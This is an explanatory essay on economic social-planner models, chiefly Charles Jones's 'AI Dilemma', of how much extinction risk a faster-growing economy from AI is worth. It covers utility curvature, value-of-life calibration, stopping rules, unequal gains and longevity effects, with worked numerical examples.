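# How fast and how widely to deploy a transformative but dangerous technology: economic planner models and AI

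## What does the planner choose, and how are lives and growth compared?

In economics, a social planner is an imagined decision maker who chooses whatever maximizes the expected total of everyone's welfare. Economists have long used this figure to study taxes, pollution and health care. In recent years, several have used it to study a technology, usually advanced AI, that could make everyone far richer but could also kill everyone. The planner chooses how to deploy the technology: how long to use it, how intensively, and in how much of the economy.

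Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, set out the best-known version in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where the planner chooses the number of years, T, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a fast rate g, so T years of use multiply consumption by e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a chance δ of human extinction. Running the AI for longer therefore creates more wealth but makes it more likely that nobody survives to enjoy it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead study a planner who spreads the technology gradually while society learns about its harms.

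Either way, the planner needs a common unit for lives and consumption. Most methods for building one are decades older than the worry about AI.

### Risk and time

The planner judges gambles by expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose life as it is now has a utility of 6 and extinction has a utility of 0. A plan with a 95 percent chance of raising utility to 6.5 and a 5 percent chance of extinction has an expected utility of about 6.2. The planner takes it because 6.2 is higher than 6.

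Under this rule, the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability. In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome writes that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. The certain death of 10 percent of the population is then as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Many people reject this conclusion. Jones acknowledges the objection and notes that a planner who thought extinction worse would accept less risk.

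The planner also discounts the future, giving welfare t years from now a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. At 1 percent a year, welfare 70 years away counts for about half as much as welfare today, and a constant flow of utility lasting forever is worth 100 times its yearly amount. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that a person's chance of dying before some future date adds to the rate at which that person discounts it. In Jones's simplest model the discount rate cancels out, because faster growth and extinction both alter the same endless stream of utility and the factor 1/ρ multiplies both. It matters in richer models, where the danger arrives at once and the gains build up slowly.

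The chance δ is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard, humanity survives T years with probability e^(−δT), so the total risk is

1 − e^(−δT).

A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years gives a total risk of 33 percent. Adding up the yearly figures would give 40 percent, which is too high because extinction can only happen once. The correction is small over short periods. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that 1 percent a month for a year comes to about 11 percent.

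Environmental economists used hazards of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. Gan traces this work from Cropper (1976) through Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996) to Polasky and colleagues (2011). In that literature, the probability of catastrophe depends on a stock the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution, so the planner chooses the level of danger as well as output.

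### Why death is zero and utility has a ceiling

Jones-style models take the standard utility function of macroeconomics and add a constant, ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person per year, and the curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) = c^(−γ) to utility. So when consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3.

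The constant matters when death is one of the options. In most of economics it would make no difference, since adding the same number to the utility of every option changes no choice. Rosen started with separate utilities for living at consumption c and for being dead, and pointed out that subtracting the utility of being dead from both leaves the ranking of every gamble unchanged. Death then has a utility of zero, and u(c) measures how much better living is than not living. The zero is only a choice of scale and implies nothing about what death is like.

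Once the utility of being dead is set to zero, the level of u matters. If γ = 2 and the constant ū is left out, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so the planner would prefer extinction however rich people became. ū therefore has to be large enough to make life worth living.

When γ is above 1, the second term of the function is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. In the table, average US consumption today is set at 1 and the utility of life today is 6, the figure from Jones's calibration.

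| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
| Infinite | no ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life one sixth better than it is now, and doubling consumption delivers half of that gain. With log utility (γ = 1), utility has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that a hundredfold increase in consumption does not double it. γ therefore determines whether unlimited consumption would have unlimited value, and Jones's estimates of acceptable extinction risk depend heavily on it.

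The ceiling on utility applies separately to each year of each person's life, so a second year adds as much as the first. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) makes this point central to its explanation of why rich countries spend so much on medicine.

### What a year of life is worth

The exchange rate between lives and consumption follows from the utility function in two steps. A year alive at consumption c is worth u(c) more than death, and one more dollar of consumption is worth u′(c). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of the year in dollars. Dividing again by c expresses it in years of the person's own consumption:

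v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

or ū + ln c in the log case.

If every dollar were worth the same, v would equal 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person consumes in it. The curvature of utility raises v because the first dollars of the year, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the last ones. v divides the total value of all the dollars by what they would total if each were worth only as much as the last. Rosen worked with the reciprocal of v, the percentage gain in utility from 1 percent more consumption, and showed that a person living off wealth will pay to reduce the risk of death only where that number is below 1, which means v is above 1.

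To put a number on v, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing one expected death, rather than the death of a particular person. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

Jones's calibration runs as follows:

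1. The value of a statistical life in the United States is about 10 million dollars, for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years.
2. Spread over those 40 years, it comes to 250,000 dollars per year of life.
3. Consumption per person is about 40,000 dollars a year.
4. The ratio is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

With today's consumption set at 1, the requirement v(1) = 6 fixes the constant ū at 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Setting v(1) to 6 means that a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6 percent of that year's consumption.

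The value of 6 barely changes with newer official figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps updating, puts the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024. Consumption per person that year was $58,499, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures*. The same division then gives 5.9.

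Other reasonable choices change this figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, kept the 10 million dollars but used consumption of 56,000, which makes the rest of a life worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 per remaining year. Dividing by 40 also gives the fortieth year the same present value as the first. Discounting at 1 percent a year would raise Jones's original figure from 6.25 to about 7.6. Estimates of the value of a statistical life also vary widely, and Hall and Jones reported a range in the literature from about two million to nine million dollars.

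For people outside the United States, 6 is probably too high. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) found that a comparable value-of-life factor averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. The utility function is also a poor fit for low incomes. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility is negative below one seventh of average US consumption, or about 5,700 dollars a year on Jones's numbers, which implies that people living on less would be better off dead. A great many people do live on less, and few of them would agree. Jones has treated this threshold as too low to matter, which is reasonable for a model of the United States, but a planner choosing for the whole world would need a different calibration.

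### Why a richer society may choose slower growth

When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, and it rises faster when γ is higher. Richer people lose more by dying and gain less from extra consumption. If consumption doubles from today's American average, v goes from 6 to 6.7 with log utility (γ = 1), to 13 with γ = 2 and to 25.5 with γ = 3.

Hall and Jones first used this to explain why US health spending rose from 5.2 percent of resources in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. As people get richer, more consumption, such as a third car, improves each year of life only a little, while spending on medicine can add years. They projected that the best share to spend on health would probably pass 30 percent by the middle of this century.

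Jones then applied the idea to growth itself in *Life and Growth* (2013), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016. The paper opens with what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, and with probability π it kills that generation. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk as long as

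ḡ > [π/(1−π)]·v(c).

The gain and the danger stay the same from one generation to the next, but v(c) keeps rising, so society should eventually stop if γ is 1 or more.

The curvature of utility strongly affects when the planner stops. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Research is then worth the risk until v reaches about 20. Starting from today's v of 6, a planner with γ = 2 stops when consumption has tripled, while a planner with log utility stops only after it has grown about a millionfold. With γ below 1 (and no constant), v never rises, so a planner who accepts the first gamble keeps accepting it forever. *The A.I. Dilemma* makes essentially the same comparison, with AI in place of research.

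The roulette model leaves out the lives that research saves, so the main model in *Life and Growth* has two kinds of ideas, one that raises consumption and one that lowers mortality. As the economy grows, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but preventing each one becomes more valuable. The outcome depends on which of these changes is faster. β is the percentage fall in mortality from 1 percent more health spending. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the planner keeps moving scientists and workers towards saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. In Jones's example, it grows 1 percent a year when 4 percent was possible. Consumption never stops growing, though, and total output grows as fast as before in the long run, because life-saving goods count as output too. Jones puts β at roughly 0.3 or below, so the condition is met if γ is above about 1.3.

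The evidence that v is rising is mixed. Jones notes that the share of American research spending that goes to health rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to around 25 percent in 2007, though he grants that other causes could explain this. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn provide more direct evidence in *Changes in the Value of Life*, where they estimate that the American value of life grew 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as income per head between 1940 and 1980. In Jones's utility function, the value of a year of life grows γ + 1/v times as fast as consumption. With v near 6, their estimate implies a γ of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, which is above the log case but below the 2 that Jones often uses. However, a meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy (2003), which Jones also cites, found that the value of life rises less than one for one with income. If that is right, v falls as people get richer, which undermines the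 argument for slowing down. Studies that follow one country over time are better suited to the model, but there are only a few.

### A yardstick, and what it leaves out

The planner is hypothetical, and its choice gives a standard against which to compare what real institutions do. Hall and Jones explained this use when they set aside Medicare and employer insurance to work out how much a nation ought to spend on health. For a dangerous technology, the comparison is with competing firms and states. Judging whether they are moving too fast requires some account of the right speed, and the planner's choice supplies one. Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

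The planner has no rivals, faces no election and never has to enforce a decision. Jones leaves open how anyone would shut AI down. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, similarly complains that Jones's later paper on safety spending does not specify who would do the spending. *Life and Growth* mentions that private choices about existential risk may involve externalities (harms or benefits to others that the person deciding does not count) but sets them aside.

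A planner with a single utility function, set to the average American, leaves out differences in how much risk people would accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13. The second person needs about five times as much growth to accept the same chance of death. Jones infers that poor people and poor countries may be more willing to gamble on AI than rich ones, and adds that the entrepreneurs building it may tolerate more risk than the average person.

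## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Once a year of life is valued in terms of consumption, a planner can weigh the danger of running an AI against the growth it brings. The simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* does this with only four numbers: the growth rate g, the annual extinction risk δ, the curvature γ and today's value of a year of life, v = 6.

### The stopping rule

Set today's consumption at 1. If the planner runs the AI for T years, consumption per person rises to c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones makes the model static. The whole extinction gamble resolves at once, and if people survive it they consume c every year from then on. A population of N people enjoying u(c) forever is worth N·u(c)/ρ after discounting, so the planner chooses T to maximize

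e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(e^(gT)).

One more year of use adds a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ·u(c) per person. It also raises consumption by a fraction g. That is g·c extra units, each worth u′(c), so the gain is g·c·u′(c). The planner keeps going while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal:

δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ·c·u′(c) turns the left side into v(c), which gives the stopping rule:

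v(c\*) = g/δ.

The planner switches the AI off when consumption reaches c\*, after T\* = ln(c\*)/g years of use. If the AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the planner runs it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

The population N cancels out, as the discount rate does, because a larger population means more people who could die and more who could become richer. Steady population growth also cancels out because it only changes the effective discount rate.

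Only the ratio of g to δ affects c\*. An AI that is twice as productive and twice as dangerous brings the planner to the same consumption, at the same total risk, in half the time. T is therefore a measure of how intensively people use the AI. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, describes it this way in its summary of a talk by Jones. Jones suspects that growth and danger go together, since an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity. If they rise in proportion, a more capable AI offers the same trade-off between consumption and risk as a weaker one.

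### What the rule gives in numbers

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At δ = 1 percent, g/δ is 10, which gives the following results.

| Curvature γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
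| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for γ = 2 takes four steps by hand:

1. With ū = 7, the value of a year of life is v(c) = 7c − 1.
2. The planner stops when 7c − 1 = 10, so c\* = 11/7, or about 1.57.
3. At 10 percent a year, consumption takes ln(1.57)/0.1 = 4.5 years to get there.
4. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5), or 4.4 percent.

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so ln c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The planner accepts a one in three chance of ending humanity for a two in three chance of reaching that level of consumption. For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

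Jones published the paper in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In July 2025 slides summarizing it, Jones again puts the acceptable risk at 33 percent for log utility, but at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The stopping rule gives 4.4 percent for γ = 2 and 2.4 percent for γ = 3, so the slides' figure is too low for the simple model, especially at γ = 2.

Even the best use of the AI may raise expected utility only slightly. Without the AI, expected utility is 6. With log utility, using the AI for 40 years raises it to 6.70, a gain of 12 percent. With γ = 2, the best choice raises it to 6.08, a gain of 1.4 percent, which a modest error in δ would eliminate.

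At δ = 2 percent the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ, because g/δ is 5 and v, the value of a year of life, is already 6. The planner starts only if δ is below g/6, which is about 1.7 percent a year at 10 percent growth. γ does not affect this threshold, because the calibration sets v at 6 today for every γ. γ affects only how long the planner continues after starting.

The same rule gives the total risk the planner accepts at other values of δ, with growth still at 10 percent.

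| Annual risk δ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log utility, the planner accepts more total risk when AI is safer, because the planner runs it for much longer: 940 years at an annual risk of 0.1 percent, compared with 140 years at 0.5 percent. Total risk approaches 63 percent as δ approaches zero. With γ = 2 it peaks at about 5.4 percent, and with γ = 3 at about 2.9 percent. Those peaks hold for every combination of g and δ, since only their ratio matters. They are more robust than the figures in Jones's own table because they don't depend on knowing how dangerous AI is.

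### Why the answer changes so much between γ = 1 and γ = 2

In every row of Jones's table, the planner stops when v has risen from 6 to 10. The rows differ in how much richer people must become for that to happen. Consumption must grow 55-fold with log utility, because v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, but a 57 percent increase is enough with γ = 2, where v rises almost in proportion to consumption.

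In the first year of use, a 1 percent risk of extinction lowers each person's expected utility by 0.06, which is 1 percent of a utility of 6, while 10 percent more consumption raises it by about 0.10. With log utility, each later year of use also adds about 0.10, because 10 percent more consumption is worth the same to the rich as to the poor. But the expected loss grows as life gets better. The planner stops when utility reaches 10, because 1 percent of it is then 0.10, as large as the gain.

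With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so as consumption grows, the yearly loss hardly changes but the gain shrinks. Once consumption reaches 1.57, another 10 percent adds only 0.064 to utility, which equals the yearly loss of 1 percent of utility. In his talks, including *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones says that people do not need a fourth flat-screen TV, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have.

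The total risk the planner accepts falls gradually as γ rises from 1 to 2, though it falls steeply just above 1. At δ = 1 percent, the planner accepts a risk of 20 percent if γ is 1.1, 11 percent if it is 1.3 and 8 percent if it is 1.5. Costa and Kahn's estimates of how the value of life has grown in America imply a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5, which would put the acceptable risk between those in Jones's log case and his γ = 2 case.

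With γ = 0.5 and v = 6 today, the planner never chooses to stop using the technology. Because v falls as people get richer, the case for continuing grows stronger every year. Expected utility eventually rises about 4 percent with each extra year of use, even as the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it falls towards zero. Few people would call that good judgment, which is a reason to doubt values of γ below 1 for choices of this kind.

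In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that the accepted risk drops even more sharply as γ rises. They consider a single gamble at the start, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 1.75 percent to, for example, 30 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts a 45 percent chance of extinction under log utility (γ = 1), 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. Jones also has a version with a single gamble, in which growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent. His planner accepts a 35 percent chance when γ is close to 1, 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3.

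The two papers use different growth rates, but that explains little of the gap at γ = 2, where utility has a ceiling and even a much richer future adds only a little. The main cause is how they scale utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000. With log utility, this makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, which is not far from Jones's 6. With γ = 1.5 it becomes about 430 years, and with γ = 2 about 47,000. Nobody behaves as though life were worth that much, since people accept small risks of death, such as crossing a road, to save a few dollars. Jones avoids the problem by resetting ū for each γ so that v stays at 6, and his figures are the better guide to how much risk is acceptable. In both papers, tolerance for risk drops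 sharply once γ passes 1.

### Disagreement between rich and poor

The stopping point c\* is an absolute level of consumption. With γ = 2 and δ = 1 percent, anyone with this utility function would want the AI to run until their own consumption reached 1.57 times today's American average, or about $63,000 a year on Jones's figures. Someone who consumes half the average would want it to run for 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk of extinction. The average American would want it to run for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes twice the average is already past the stopping point and would not want it to start.

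At δ = 2 percent, the average American would refuse too, but anyone consuming less than about $34,000 a year, which includes most people in the world, would still want to begin. A vote among Americans could therefore have a different result from a vote among all of humanity, even if every voter had the same information and values.

With log utility, people disagree much less. At δ = 1 percent, the person with half the average income would want 47 years of use, and the person with twice the average would want 33. The curvature of the utility function therefore determines how much people with different incomes disagree, as well as how much risk the average person accepts.

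This makes the behavior of AI developers puzzling. The firms building the most advanced AI are mostly in rich countries, and very rich people own and run many of them. If only wealth mattered, these people should be the most cautious. Someone who consumes 100 times the American average has a v of 10.6 even with log utility, so they would not accept a 1 percent annual risk in exchange for 10 percent growth. With γ = 2, their v would be 699.

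They must be eager for some other reason. They may think the risk is much smaller, expect their own gains to be much larger than 10 percent a year, or care about things other than consumption. Jones suspects that they tolerate more risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same, based on the public careers of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and add that competition may force even a cautious leader to gamble. They argue that if a few such people make the decision, humanity as a whole will act as if it were far less risk-averse than the average person.

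### When a few people gain and everyone bears the risk

In the simple model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but an actual AI boom could leave many people out. Suppose everyone starts with average American consumption and the AI still raises total consumption by 10 percent a year, but all of the increase goes to a tenth of the population. Consumption stays flat for the other nine tenths, and everyone faces the same 1 percent annual risk of extinction.

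| Who chooses, and who gains | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, everyone gains equally | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Planner, all gains go to a tenth | 9 months | under 4 months |
| The tenth who gain, choosing for themselves | 25 years | 3 years |
| Everyone else, choosing for themselves | never | never |

The planner now stops much sooner because the winners' consumption doubles within a year and further gains to them soon lose value, while the danger to the other nine tenths does not shrink. Under log utility, the total extinction risk the planner accepts falls from 33 percent to less than 1 percent. Jones's most striking result therefore depends on sharing the gains widely, as well as on low curvature.

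Unequal gains also undermine the prediction that poor countries will readily accept the risk. With γ = 2, a country at half the American average would accept a 1 percent annual risk for only 2.5 percent extra growth, but it has to receive that growth. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, points out that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and leading AI companies. Other countries have to rent computing power from them and cannot tax it in the same way. If only 2 of the 10 points of growth reached a poorer country, it too should refuse.

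Some people could end up worse off even if nothing goes wrong. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household whose share of the economy halves when AI raises total consumption by half, so that it consumes a quarter less than before. It cannot protect itself by buying a stake in the AI companies, because much of the equity is private or in firms that do not exist yet. A sufficiently cautious household would pay to stop AI development even if it thought a gain was more likely than a loss. An AI system generated all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen warns that this result is correct only without extinction risk. The generated text also omits the constant ū from its utility function, and this omission makes extinction better than any level of consumption. The basic argument is still sound without extinction risk.

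If AI makes an economy many times larger, Jones observes, there would be enormous wealth to redistribute. A modest tax on the winners could then leave everyone else better off than before. The planner's choice of T, the time to run the AI, therefore depends on whether governments will share that wealth. A planner who is unsure that they will should run the AI for less time than Jones's table indicates.

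### How far the assumptions matter

Jones calls his two risk rates "completely made up" and says that the range of uncertainty surely includes both. At 1.7 percent, which lies between the two rates, the planner's decision switches from running the AI for years to not running it at all. The simple model therefore shows which facts the decision depends on, and how strongly, but cannot settle whether to run the AI.

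The stopping rule is the same if growth and danger build up year by year instead of arriving all at once, and if consumption stays level after the AI is turned off. The trade-off doesn't change, because at any point another year of use still risks the entire future with probability δ and, if humanity survives, still raises consumption in every later year by a fraction g.

The assumption that the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off matters far more. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, consumption would rise by 57 percent in about 23 years without the AI. The planner with γ = 2 is therefore accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction to reach that level about 18 years sooner.

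In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by letting the danger build up over time and allowing 2 percent growth whenever the AI is off. In one case, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all. Houlden finds smaller effects when the AI would bring much faster growth, since 2 percent is then a poor substitute.

The discount rate also matters again, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver many of the same gains. With log utility and background growth of g₀, the stopping rule becomes

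6 + ln c\* + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The right side is smaller than before because the AI now adds only the difference between the two growth rates. The new term on the left, g₀/ρ, is the value of the ordinary growth that extinction would end, and it is larger for a more patient planner. At g = 10 percent, g₀ = 2 percent and δ = 1 percent, a planner who discounts at 2 percent a year runs the AI for 10 years instead of 40, and one who discounts at 1 percent never runs it. With γ = 2, the planner does not run the AI at any discount rate below 7 percent.

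So Jones's 4 percent for γ = 2 no longer holds once background growth is included, if the danger lasts as long as the AI runs. The version with a single gamble also includes 2 percent background growth, yet it allows 4.9 percent, because one gamble brings fast growth forever. In the simple model, each additional year of fast growth requires another gamble. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI's dangers are mostly one-time or continue for as long as people use it, even when the total risk is the same.

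Growth of 10 percent is an optimistic assumption. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not lift American growth above its usual 2 percent, and Jones suggests that AI may just be the latest invention needed to keep it there. Tasks that remain hard to automate could hold back the rest of the economy, however good AI becomes at everything else. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that consumption and survival leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. For instance, if people lost work they valued, a 10 percent rise in consumption would overstate how much better off they were.

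The acceptable risk of extinction falls in proportion to g. Even with no background growth, an AI that raised consumption by 4 percent a year would be worth starting only if the annual risk were below 0.67 percent. With 2 percent growth, the limit would be 0.33 percent.

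## What if the technology also lengthens lives?

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. The simple model leaves this out, but in Jones's second model, the one with a single gamble, AI can lower the death rate as well as raise consumption.

The planner in this model decides only once, either to adopt the AI for good or never to use it. Adoption carries a one-time chance δ that everyone dies immediately. If humanity survives, the danger is over, and people enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives from then on. With U standing for total discounted welfare, the planner adopts the AI if

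(1 − δ) · U(with) > U(without).

The risk cutoff δ\* is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ\* = 1 − U(without)/U(with).

If surviving with the AI would be worth 25 percent more than carrying on without it, the ratio of the value without the AI to the value of surviving with it is 0.8, so the planner accepts any risk up to 20 percent.

### The formula and the cutoffs

Births add to the population at rate b and deaths reduce it at rate m. Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at rate g. The planner adds up everyone's utility at each date and discounts it at ρ. Population growth gives later dates more weight and discounting gives them less, so the weight falls at a combined rate of r = ρ − b + m. For γ above 1, total welfare is

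U(g, m) = N₀ · [ ū/r − (1/(γ−1)) · 1/(r + (γ−1)g) ],

where N₀ is today's population, which cancels out of the cutoff. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had already reached the ceiling on utility. The second term subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks as consumption grows.

Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent and life expectancy is 100 years. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption becomes infinite on the first day, an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The third row of the table uses the same formula for a case Jones leaves out, in which AI lengthens lives but does not raise growth.

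| What the AI brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Halved mortality, growth still 2% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% growth and halved mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and halved mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The first column uses γ = 1.01. At γ = 1, utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

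For γ = 2, where ū is 7, the infinite-consumption case is short enough to work by hand:

1. Without AI, welfare per person alive today is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
2. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall, so welfare becomes 350.
3. The cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.
4. If mortality also halves, r falls to 1.5 percent and welfare becomes 7/0.015, or about 467.
5. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/467, or 30.4 percent.

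The 7.1 percent is 1/7 times 1/2. Life today already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite consumption can add only the last seventh. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would deliver half of that seventh anyway, once the planner has discounted it. For any γ above 1, the same two factors are

δ\* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r),

where v is the value of a year of life today and g₀ is growth without AI.

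Longer lives account for most of the 30.4 percent cutoff. If mortality halves and growth stays at 2 percent, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035, or about 438, and the cutoff is 25.8 percent. Adding infinite consumption raises the cutoff by less than five percentage points. A planner with γ = 2 should therefore care far more about whether AI will cure diseases than about how rich it will make people. Jones assumes the halving for illustration and does not forecast it.

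### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

The ceiling applies to each year separately, so it does not reduce the value of extra years. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them. Each year is worth u(c) in both cases, so u(c) cancels when the planner compares the two. Jones describes them as "in the same units". The values in the third row of the table therefore hardly change with γ, while those in the first two rows fall sharply as γ rises.

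The cutoff for longer lives alone is close to 25 percent because halving mortality lowers r by a quarter, from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Life expectancy doubles, but the planner gives little weight to many of the extra years because they are so far away. Without that discounting, doubling the length of life would justify a risk of about 50 percent.

In the simple model, Houlden shows, population growth offsets extinction risk one for one. If running the AI also makes the population grow at rate n, the stopping rule becomes

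v(c\*) = g/(δ − n).

With g = 10 percent, δ = 1 percent and γ = 2, the planner originally ran the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4.4 percent. If the AI also added half a percent a year to the population, the planner would run it for 11 years and accept a risk of about 10 percent. If it added 1 percent or more, the planner would never turn it off.

### Why caring more about the future can favor the gamble

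If the AI does not reduce mortality, the cutoff falls as r falls, because a planner who discounts less has more to lose from extinction. It reaches zero when r does. At γ = 2, lowering r from 2 percent to 0.55 percent reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and a patient planner will not risk an endless future just to get them there sooner.

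When AI also halves mortality, lower discounting has the opposite effect. Jones sets ρ − b at −0.45 percent, which makes r 0.55 percent without the AI but only 0.05 percent with it. This doesn't require a negative discount rate, because with a birth rate of 1 percent, ρ would be 0.55 percent. At γ = 2, welfare is about 1,230 without the AI and 14,000 with it, and the cutoff jumps to 91 percent. It is also 91 percent at γ = 3.

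The philosopher Toby Ord proves a result in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) that helps explain the reversal. Suppose a technology would multiply everyone's utility at every future date by k, and humanity survives its development with probability s. Developing it breaks even at s = 1/k, whatever the discount rate and however the population changes over time, because both scale the gain and the loss equally. A technology that made life twice as good would be worth a risk of up to 50 percent, however patient the planner. But the proof requires that the technology not change the size of the population. In Jones's second model, the death rate falls while the birth rate stays fixed, so the population permanently grows half a percentage point faster per year. The value of that extra growth depends on the discount rate.

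Longer lives are worth a great deal in the 91 percent case. Half of all the welfare in the future with AI arrives after nearly 1,400 years, when the population would be about 1,000 times what it would have been without AI. Starting from today's population, that is some eight trillion people. The value therefore comes mainly from compounding population growth, and much less from individuals living to 200.

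Jones anticipates this objection and replies with a second example. Suppose N people are born each year, everyone lives for exactly L years, and the planner does not discount at all. Welfare per year is then

(1 − δ) · N · L · u(c).

Doubling L doubles welfare, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. Population no longer grows without end in this example, and Jones concludes that the endless growth was not important.

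That answers only part of the objection. The cutoff has fallen from 91 percent to 50 percent, but the gain still comes from a larger population, which doubles when lifespans double. If people who live twice as long have half as many children per year, N · L stays the same and longer lives add nothing to total welfare. In that case, with 10 percent growth and γ = 2, the cutoff in Jones's main calibration would fall from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent.

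Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine how the chance of dying affects the rate at which different decision makers discount the future. A selfish individual adds the ordinary death rate to the risk of extinction, since either one would end that person's life. A planner who sums everyone's utility subtracts the birth rate from that total. If births equal deaths, they cancel, and only the risk of extinction remains. Such a planner places no value on longer life in itself, and sees no difference between one person living for 200 years and two people living for 100 years each, one after the other.

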